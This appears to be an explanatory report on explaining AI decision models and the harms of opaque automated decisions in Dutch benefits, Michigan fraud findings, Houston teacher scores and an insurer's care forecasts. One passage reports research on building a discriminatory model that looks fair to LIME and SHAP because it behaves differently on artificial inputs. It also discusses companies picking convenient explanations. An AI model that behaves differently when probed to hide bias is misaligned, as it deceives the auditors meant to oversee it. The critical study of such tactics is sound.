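A justification written by the bank's staff can meet this claim only if the decision depends on the reasons it gives. If the letter cites debts above 40% of income, the bank should be willing to approve the same applicant with debts of 35%. If the model would still return 0.71 for her because of the casual note, the letter is misleading, even though everything in it is true.

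The bank could give honest reasons more easily if it asked the model narrower questions, such as whether her income is steady and whether she can afford the monthly payments, instead of whether she will repay. If the model returned 0.93 for steady income and 0.38 for affordability, the bank could tell her that the refusal was about affordability, and she could send evidence that a debt is nearly paid off. The bank still would not know whether the 0.38 came from her debts or from the tone of her note. To find out, someone would have to take the stored application, rewrite the note in formal English and run the model again.

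## Explanations worked out from outside the model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that someone works out afterwards, from outside the model. The bank could get one by rewriting the loan applicant's note, running the model again and using any change in the answer to infer what the answer depended on. This method works on any model that accepts requests, including Jev, which outsiders cannot inspect.

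Delaunay tried several methods of this kind on open decision models. One input was an invented emergency-department note about a 31-year-old man with two signs of a stroke, a drooping face and slurred speech, which had begun suddenly 40 minutes earlier. The note also mentioned that he had reading glasses and seasonal allergies, and that he had come by ambulance because a relative insisted. Tev1-4B gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care.

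### Four ways to explain one triage note

Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of the model's answer for the full note $s$, and $p(s_{-i})$ the probability of the same answer when word $i$ is missing. The importance of the word is

$$\phi_i=p(s)-p(s_{-i}).$$

The stroke note has 44 words, so this takes 45 requests. The highest-scoring word was "minutes" (0.008), followed by "droop" (0.007), "glasses" (0.005) and "arrived" (0.005). Taken at face value, these scores mean that the reading glasses mattered almost as much as the drooping face, and that no word mattered much.

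LIME deletes random combinations of words from the note and sends the model several hundred of the resulting versions. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's probability by adding up one weight for each word still present. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights are the explanation, and the top three here were "droop" (0.061), "slurred" (0.052) and "sudden" (0.032).

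SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the note is built up one word at a time, each word gets credit for the change in probability when it is added. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. These values add up to the difference in probability between the full note and an empty one. With 44 words there are nearly 18 trillion combinations, so Delaunay estimated the values from 512 of them. The top three words were "slurred" (0.154), "ambulance" (0.146) and "sudden" (0.128).

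A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the answer. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the closest input that gets a different answer, though search programs often return one that is only close. For the stroke note, an invented example is "The answer would have been no if he had had the droop and the slurring since birth." A patient or an applicant can use a sentence like that more easily than a list of word scores. But several different changes may reverse the same answer, and whoever runs the search decides which one to report.

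### Why decision models are easy to probe

LIME and SHAP need hundreds of numerical answers about a single note. A decision model already returns numbers, but a chatbot may word its reply differently each time without changing its meaning, so an investigator first has to turn the replies into numbers, for example by measuring how similar two texts are.

A decision model is also fast enough for hundreds of requests per explanation. On one consumer graphics card, Delaunay ran all 512 versions of a message in 13 to 54 seconds on the five faster models. Qwen3.5-4B took about 29 seconds per answer when it reasoned in writing, so the same explanation would take about four hours if it handled one request at a time. At Jev's launch price, 512 requests of 300 tokens would cost less than a cent.

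This speed comes from running the network only once per answer, which ordinary language models can also do. Reading the first-token probabilities from Gemma4-8B took 71 seconds for the 512 versions, while the decision model Nimble-9B took 290 seconds.

Identical requests returned identical numbers on Ollama, so any difference between two versions had to come from the deleted words. Jev's numbers vary slightly between identical requests, and that variation is larger than any leave-one-out score in the stroke note. To measure effects that small on Jev, an investigator would have to send each version many times and average the results.

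### When an important cue looks unimportant

Leave-one-out did badly on the stroke note because the note contains redundant cues. Slurred speech and the word "droop" each suggest a stroke even without the other. The effect of removing one cue is easier to see in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two redundant cues that support an answer lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8. The odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1, which is a large loss of evidence. But the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so leave-one-out gives the cue a score of 0.046 and makes it look unimportant. Losing strong evidence barely lowers a probability that is already close to 1, which is called the saturation problem.

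SHAP deals with this by also testing each cue when the other is absent. Suppose the probability is 0.943 with either cue alone and 0.10 with neither. In half of the possible orders a cue comes first and raises the probability by 0.843, and in the other half it comes second and raises it by 0.046. Each cue's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.44, which is nearly ten times its leave-one-out score.

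An investigator can also compute SHAP values in log-odds instead of probabilities. This takes no extra requests, because the same answers can be converted, and it should reveal cues that saturation hides.

### Testing explanations against known answers

To test an explanation of ordinary text, Delaunay deleted the words ranked highest in the explanation and measured how far the probability fell. A faithful explanation should produce a large fall. The test used 60 pairs of sentences and 40 triage notes, and covered six of the seven decision models (the largest was too slow). Both versions of SHAP clearly beat leave-one-out. Switching to log-odds made no consistent difference. The average fall was between 0.48 and 0.60 depending on the model, and the two versions of SHAP never differed by more than 0.014.

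The triage notes also showed that a convincing explanation can be a poor one. On the smallest Tev1 model, about 55% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest came from the sentences describing clinical signs, compared with about 48% for SHAP. A doctor would probably have preferred the leave-one-out lists, but deleting the words SHAP ranked highest changed the model's answer more.

In ordinary text, the words that caused a model's decision aren't known in advance, so Delaunay also tested cases with a known cause. In 300 cases, the question itself contained a rule, for example that any note mentioning the code word "saffron" counts as an emergency. The models with at least 3 billion parameters followed these rules in 85% to 96% of cases. Delaunay then tested whether the explanation methods could find the code words in a sample of cases where the model had followed the rule. The table shows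 how many of the methods' top-ranked words were code words.

| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP, probability | SHAP, log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one code word | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| either of two | 64% | 74% | 98% | 99% |
| any of three | 66% | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| both of two | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

The failures of leave-one-out and LIME are where saturation predicts them, in notes with several code words of which one would have been enough.

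Even a perfect list of code words leaves something out. "Either of two" and "both of two" produce the same list, with equal credit for both words, although deleting one word reverses the answer only under the "both" rule. Four requests can separate the rules. Let $v$ be the probability of an emergency when only the words in brackets remain:

$$I=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

If either word is enough, the result is something like $0.98-0.98-0.98+0.02=-0.96$. If the model needs both, it is $0.98-0.02-0.02+0.02=0.96$. A negative result means the words are redundant, and a positive one means they work only together.

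The choice between probabilities and log-odds did matter for finding such pairs. The task was to pick out the code words from the five highest-ranked words and identify the type of rule. Log-odds raised the success rate from 88% to 98% for "either of two" and from 83% to 96% for "any of three", but lowered it from 100% to 91% for "both of two". Delaunay attributes the loss to probabilities near zero, where log-odds exaggerate meaningless differences. When a probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, the log-odds drop by 1.6, almost as much as when the strong cue is lost in the saturation example.

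In a further test of whether explanations help predict a model's answers, four other models guessed how the smallest Tev1 model would answer 55 notes, many of which contained only some of the code words. The largest, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time both without an explanation and with SHAP's word scores. When it was also told which pairs were redundant and which worked only together, it was right 98% of the time. One of the other models improved about as much, but the remaining two gained almost nothing. The test was small and used no human readers, but it suggests that a bank could give an applicant an accurate list of the words that counted against her without helping her work out which changes would get her the loan.

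Planted rules are also much simpler than real decisions. In a check on the pairs of sentences, a formula that added up word effects explained only about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities across the altered texts. The word scores may identify the words that matter, but they describe very little of how the model combines them.

### Strange inputs and convenient explanations

Deleting words produces texts that nobody would write, such as "There is facial and speech that started ago." A model's answer to such a fragment may be weak evidence of how it treats a real note. Slack and colleagues, whose work Delaunay cites, showed that someone can build a discriminatory model that passes for fair under LIME and SHAP because it behaves differently on inputs that look artificial. An investigator can write natural counterfactuals by hand, but a fluent rewrite usually changes several things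 at once. For example, a formal version of the loan applicant's note might also be longer and mention her business earlier.

The methods also disagree with each other. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP each ranked a different word first for the stroke note, and SHAP ranked "ambulance" second, although it came from the sentence that the test included as a distraction. Such disagreement is a warning to researchers, but a company facing a complaint can exploit it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that whoever provides the explanation can pick one that suits their interests from among many, without anyone being able to tell. An applicant should therefore ask who chose the method and whether they chose it before seeing the result.

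Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. They prove that, for data in tables such as loan forms, common methods including SHAP and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. If the bank's model can be arbitrarily complex, it might still refuse her with $1,100 less. The same methods become informative for suitably simple models, such as short decision trees or formulas whose output changes only gradually.

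Decision models come with no such guarantee, and the large swings in accuracy when researchers reworded a question suggest that these models can be quite irregular. Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, because the proof covers any finite number of them. A more direct approach is for the bank to run the model on the changes the applicant could actually make and tell her the results.

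If a company has a chatbot write the reasons for a decision model's answers, those reasons are only guesses. The company could test a guess by changing the fact it cites in the file and running the decision model again. If the answer changes, that fact mattered. If the answer stays the same, the fact may have played no part, or another reason may have been enough on its own.

### Rudin's alternative

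In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining one model with another. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is in that 10%.

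An explanation can also predict a model's answers correctly but for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and similar facts, which are correlated with race, so the formula could match its scores without using the same information. (Even then, COMPAS could still have a disparate impact on Black defendants.)

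Rudin wants organisations to stop explaining such models and use ones that people can read. An algorithm called CORELS produced one with three rules for the same task. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant could check the three rules in a minute, but if clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries on COMPAS forms, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

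Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, readable models are not less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or debt. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, yet readable models did just as well. Rudin suggests that this may be common because many different models often fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

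Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A milder version would make companies report how accurate the readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version, in which the company has to prove that no readable model comes close, and says that black boxes would then probably rarely qualify. A seller of decision models could hardly prove that for the van loan, since most of the information that predicts repayment is in the form and the bank statements.

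The case for simple models is weaker for free text, because nobody can write three rules that work on an arbitrary clinical note. However, Rudin describes a project on electrical failures in New York, where the data included written trouble tickets and cable records from the 1890s. The team turned these into meaningful columns, and the most accurate predictors it found were simple models built on those columns. Creating the columns took skilled people a lot of work, which buyers of a decision model hope to avoid.

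Other researchers think Rudin asks too much of explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) notes that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, and argues that approximate explanations are also valuable if people know their limits and test them. In one study, explanations of a neural network drew researchers' attention to fat cells in the pancreas. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that fat cells were closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with type 2 diabetes. That finding holds even if the explanations misdescribed the network. But Oh limits the argument to science and to models that researchers can access. The loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model itself, and she can't answer that question with a separate measurement.

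Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, criticise the readable models instead. Suppose a decision tree first separates renters from owners, then refuses anyone in either group whose debts exceed 40% of income. A renter who follows her path through the tree will read that the bank refused her because she rents and has high debts, although the debts alone were enough. In larger trees, most of the listed reasons may be superfluous, and people rarely spot them. However, they also show that, for such models, software can quickly find a set of reasons with none superfluous and prove it correct. A readable model therefore keeps an advantage over a neural network, even if people need help reading it.

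*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* attributes to Watson and colleagues an argument from medicine for using whatever works best. That argument conflicts with Rudin's proposal only where the opaque model is more accurate, which someone has to check in each case by building a readable model and comparing the two.

### Letting a solver make the decision

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's entry requirements into logical conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. VERDICT then uses a solver, rather than the language model, to derive the decision. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

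Suppose a trial accepts adults with a kidney function of at least 60 who have never had chemotherapy. A patient is 58 and has a kidney function of 52, and the record does not mention chemotherapy. Hospital policy is to assume that unrecorded treatments did not happen. VERDICT marks the age and the kidney function as observed and the absence of chemotherapy as assumed. The solver finds that the patient does not qualify, and a related solver looks for the smallest set of facts that would have to change for the patient to qualify. In this case, that is only the kidney function. If a new test shows 63, a doctor can enter it and run the solver again. The patient now qualifies, but the absence of chemotherapy is still listed as an assumption for someone to check.

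In this design, the counterfactual comes from the same logic as the decision, so changing the stated facts is guaranteed to reverse the result. Systems that decide in text lack this guarantee. When the researchers edited patients' records to remove the obstacles listed in these systems' output, the decision changed in only 27% to 65% of cases. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about a fifth of them faulty.

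The solver did not make VERDICT less accurate. On 363 patient-trial pairs with official judgements, its $F_1$ was 0.828 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.776 for the best text-only system using the same model. A clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of two text-only systems in 24 of 32 cases, with five ties, although one person's preferences are weak evidence.

The guarantee covers only the logical version of the case. If the language model misreads the record, the solver's logic will be valid but its decision will be wrong. Such translation errors explained 10 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the official judgements. Another 31 came from the assumptions about missing information. A hospital that disagrees with those assumptions can change them and run the solver again. The records were synthetic, and real ones are longer and messier, so translation errors may well be more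 common in practice.

A bank could adapt this design by having a decision model answer narrow questions, then applying written lending rules to the answers to make the decision. A clerk could check each answer against the applicant's bank statements and correct any that the tone of the applicant's note had distorted.

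## People affected by decisions nobody could explain

A clerk can correct a model's answer only with access to the file, enough time and some idea of what to look for. Dutch tax officials, Michigan's unemployment agency, Houston's school district and the largest US health insurer all used software that gave staff a score, a finding or a forecast about a person. All four systems are older than ChatGPT, and none could hold a conversation. Inquiries and lawsuits have revealed much of what happened, though one case is still in court.

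### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to give each application for childcare benefit a score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications, and officials got no information about why a score was high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros.

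The score only selected people for a check, and the financial ruin came from how officials and the highest administrative court read the law. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove part of their childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received 10,000 euros and could not document a payment of 400 euros had to repay all 10,000. The court did not abandon this reading until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as grossly negligent or worse, which barred them from repaying in instalments.

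Parents received demands for documents or money, often without learning what was missing, and some who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, and journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer uncovered the rest. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned a month later. Officials then estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected.

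The model did not select all of them. An anti-fraud team picked the Ombudsman's 200 families because they used the same childminding agency. For the parents the model did select, a stated reason could have helped. An official who saw "no Dutch citizenship" beside the score might have recognised the discrimination, and a parent who learned that one receipt was missing could have sent it. But if the receipt did not exist, the parent would still have had to repay the whole year's benefit.

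### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and when they disagreed, it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. A person accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000.

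Claimants' lawsuits describe how honest people ended up in this position. They allege that MiDAS spread earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven. MiDAS would assign $500 to every week, so the seven truthful reports would look false. Claimants also say MiDAS sent its questionnaires to online accounts they no longer checked and treated a failure to respond as fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal appeals court assumed allegations like these were true to decide whether the case could continue, but it did not find that they were.

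The error rates come from the agency's own review. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Human involvement did not make the findings reliable, since 44% were wrong in another 22,589 cases where a person had been involved to some degree. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference between their error rates does not measure exactly what the staff contributed.

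Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern and sued in 2015, the year the agency stopped the fully automated findings. The state's auditor criticised the system in 2016. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million. A notice that gave the disputed figure, such as "$500 in the week of 2 June", would have let the worker in the example reply with a payslip. The agency could have seen the same mistake in thousands of files if the system had recorded its calculations.

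### Teachers' scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers with a score calculated by the software company SAS. The score estimated how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with those of other pupils in Texas. The district could end a teacher's contract over low scores. Teachers saw the score but could not check the calculation, because SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district.

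The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge wrote that without this information the scores would remain "a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with the limited access the lawsuit provided. According to the ruling, a mistake in one teacher's score was also hard to correct, because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores.

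The judge let the teachers pursue their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, and rejected their other claims. The parties settled that October, and the district promised not to end contracts over scores that teachers could not verify. No court found that any score was wrong. Perhaps most were right, but a teacher whose score included another class's results by mistake had no way to discover it. Teachers could have checked their scores with the formula and a list of the pupils and test results behind each one. An explanation in words, such as "your pupils progressed less than expected", would not have given them anything more to check.

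### nH Predict and the end of a nursing-home stay

The US government pays private insurers to cover older people through Medicare Advantage plans. After a hospital stay, these plans may cover some weeks in a skilled nursing facility. The company naviHealth manages the nursing facility stays for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought it in 2020.

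UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of naviHealth's tool, nH Predict. The tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in the facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve care, and they send doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who alone can refuse it. According to the company, these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

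The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that the tool in effect replaced the doctors. Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days, and the family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Potter, a critic of the industry, also cites news reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

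*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a document projecting that a patient admitted in June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer says that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The timing suggests that the projection may have influenced the refusal, but it is weak evidence on its own, because an accurate projection would also fall close to the day a careful doctor ended the stay.

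The forecast could also affect when care is refused, even if no doctor ever looks at it. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient. A doctor can refuse care only when a case arrives, so a forecast of 17 days may bring the first possible refusal forward from, say, day 24. Even a doctor who judges the case independently could then refuse care earlier than they would have without the tool.

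#### What the denial figures can show

The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. These figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict than they appear, because they cover admissions and the lawsuit is mostly about patients whose coverage ended during a stay. A company presentation from January 2022 said that coordinators used the tool to determine the best placement for patients leaving hospital, but UnitedHealthcare told the senators that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

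UnitedHealth also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of admission reviews. In June 2024, UnitedHealthcare still refused 12.9% of requests, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). If the company's date is right, something other than the tool was keeping the refusal rate high by then, such as the coverage rules or the instructions to staff. That would also weaken the case that the tool caused the earlier rise.

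The public debate has centred on a "90% error rate". Potter explains that this figure is an allegation based only on refusals that patients appealed, which were about 0.2% of the total, according to the complaint. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18 of those appeals. The figure doesn't show whether the other 9,980 refusals were mostly right or mostly wrong.

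Official figures are better, though they cover admissions at many insurers and do not measure nH Predict. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. The hospital association AHA adds that naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers made the decision themselves and 9% for other contractors.

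At these rates, every 1,000 refusals lead to about 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong. The share could be as high as 99%, because nobody reviewed the 820 refusals that went unchallenged. Even 17% is a high error rate for decisions about whether frail people get nursing care. However, some reversals may have relied on documents that arrived only with the appeal, and in those cases the first reviewer may have judged an incomplete file correctly.

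#### What patients learn, and where the case stands

A patient whose coverage is ending gets a standard notice. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, a detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals, so the family has to decide whether to appeal before it knows what to argue against. If the first notice said "can now walk 50 metres and needs therapy only three days a week", a relative at the bedside could tell whether that was true.

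A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the court will have to determine whether the company kept that promise. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code.

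The plaintiffs could make progress without the code. They need each patient's projected end date, the review dates, what the doctor had on screen, and the date coverage ended. With these records, an expert could compare similar patients before and after July 2019 and check whether refusals cluster around the projected end date more closely than the review schedule alone would explain.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. The parties were still arguing over the pleadings in August. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) opposes a late defence against the plaintiffs' claim that members overpaid for insurance that did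 not include the promised reviews.

Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In August 2025, a judge allowed claims of fraud and breach of contract to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond on class-action status.

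### Which of these faults a decision model would share

The missing explanation was only one of several things that went wrong, and in some of the cases it was not the main one.

| Fault | Clearest example | With a modern decision model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rules | Dutch parents repaying a whole year's benefit | Unchanged, because the rules are in the law and the surrounding program |
| Bad data | Michigan's evenly spread earnings, as alleged | Possible, and the model can also misread a text |
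| Biased model | Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk | Possible, with no labelled field to give it away |
| Secrecy | Houston's teacher scores | Depends on the vendor: Jev is closed, Clef is open |
| Officials who could not or did not question the output | Dutch officials who saw only a high score | Likely, unless the organisation gives them evidence and time |

The older systems are in some respects a poor guide to the risks of decision models. MiDAS compared numbers, so it could not use a worker's written account of losing a job in week six. A decision model could read that account and might prevent the false accusation if the developer asked it the right question. But this would also create new risks, because the worker's English could affect the model's answer.

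Mistakes should also be easier to correct than in Houston, because a decision model scores each case separately. An agency can fix one file and rerun the model on it without changing anyone else's result.

A decision model may be worse than MiDAS in another respect, because a benefits office can ask it "Is this claim fraudulent?" and start using the untested answers the same afternoon. MiDAS took a large contract and years of work to build, and somebody could in principle have objected during that time.

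### What reviewers do with a score

UnitedHealth's defence depends on a doctor making the final decision, and many other organisations also rely on a human reviewer. These reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Its strength varies widely between experiments.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system, with no reasons given. The least experienced group chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the most experienced group's accuracy still fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

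Rosbach and colleagues found a milder effect in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's estimate, which may partly explain why they made this mistake so rarely.

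Adding explanations to AI decisions has worked poorly as a remedy. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on case descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Some of the AI scores they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

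| | Score alone | Score and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The highlighted areas were sometimes plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. But the clinicians recovered only about two of the 11 points they had lost, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Written explanations can increase people's trust without making them more careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on answers that included an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that text helps a reviewer mainly when it contains something to check.

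Training in the use of AI does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Those who saw a chatbot's advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The advice was fluent prose, so a bank that replaced its decision model with a chatbot would still face automation bias.

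These experiments planted far more errors than a good system makes, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer. In real work, rarer errors may make reviewers less alert, while the consequences may make them more careful. Evidence from real offices is scarce and hard to interpret. Minutes that the Senate staff obtained from UnitedHealthcare show that when the company tested a different tool for sorting requests in 2021, reviews became faster and refusals more common. The company said refusals rose because the tool led reviewers to evidence they had missed. But reviewers might equally have become more willing to refuse requests that the tool had set aside for them. To tell these explanations apart, independent doctors would have to judge a sample of the refused cases without knowing the tool's recommendations.

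Organisations can reduce automation bias by changing when the reviewer sees the score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested measures such as making people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. They also take time, and organisations usually buy a model to save time. In the loan applicant's case, the bank could have a clerk judge the file before seeing the 0.71, at least for a random sample of refusals, and count how often the clerk and the model disagree.

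### A breast-cancer score that worked

A Swedish trial shows that an unexplained score can help people when the organisation using it is set up differently. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening, in which an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on some images but gave no reasons. The radiologists decided whom to call back.

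The main measure of accuracy is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. A cancer counts as missed if it comes to light between a clear result and the next screening. With AI, screening found 338 cancers and missed 82. Without it, screening found 262 and missed 93:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%\qquad\qquad\frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

False alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had shown that it also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

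The result is somewhat less impressive than the two percentages make it seem. The groups were almost the same size, and screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared between screenings, the two numbers would be closer. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. The trial does show that radiologists can do much less reading without more cancers appearing before the next screening.

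Defenders of unexplained medicine ask for this kind of evidence, and several features of screening made it possible to collect. The researchers randomly chose which women the AI scored, so the groups were otherwise alike. A radiologist looked at every image, whatever its score, and could see much of the evidence the AI had used. Most importantly, the researchers could follow up the women with clear results as well as those called back, whereas a bank cannot do the same with the applicants it refuses.

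An insurer could run a similar trial of a tool like nH Predict. It could hide the forecast from a random half of the coordinators, then compare how long patients stay, how many return to hospital and how many win an appeal. Predictions of benefit fraud are harder to test because waiting two years does not reveal whether a parent cheated. The tax office would have to draw a random sample of claims, including low-scoring ones, and have investigators examine each one thoroughly without seeing the score.

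## Records, reasons and responsibility

Finding a pattern of errors, explaining one decision and holding someone responsible require different information. Investigators who examine a random sample of benefit claims can find out how often a tax office's score is wrong, but that doesn't explain why the office stopped a particular parent's payment or establish who has to compensate the parent.

### What an auditor, an applicant and a court need

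An audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated standard, preferably by someone who did not build it. An auditor of the bank that refused the van loan would want the records of thousands of applications, including the approved ones, because the auditor couldn't tell from a single file whether the bank approves, for example, 56% of one group and 44% of another.

The applicant needs the reasons for one decision, and statistics about other people's applications cannot supply them.

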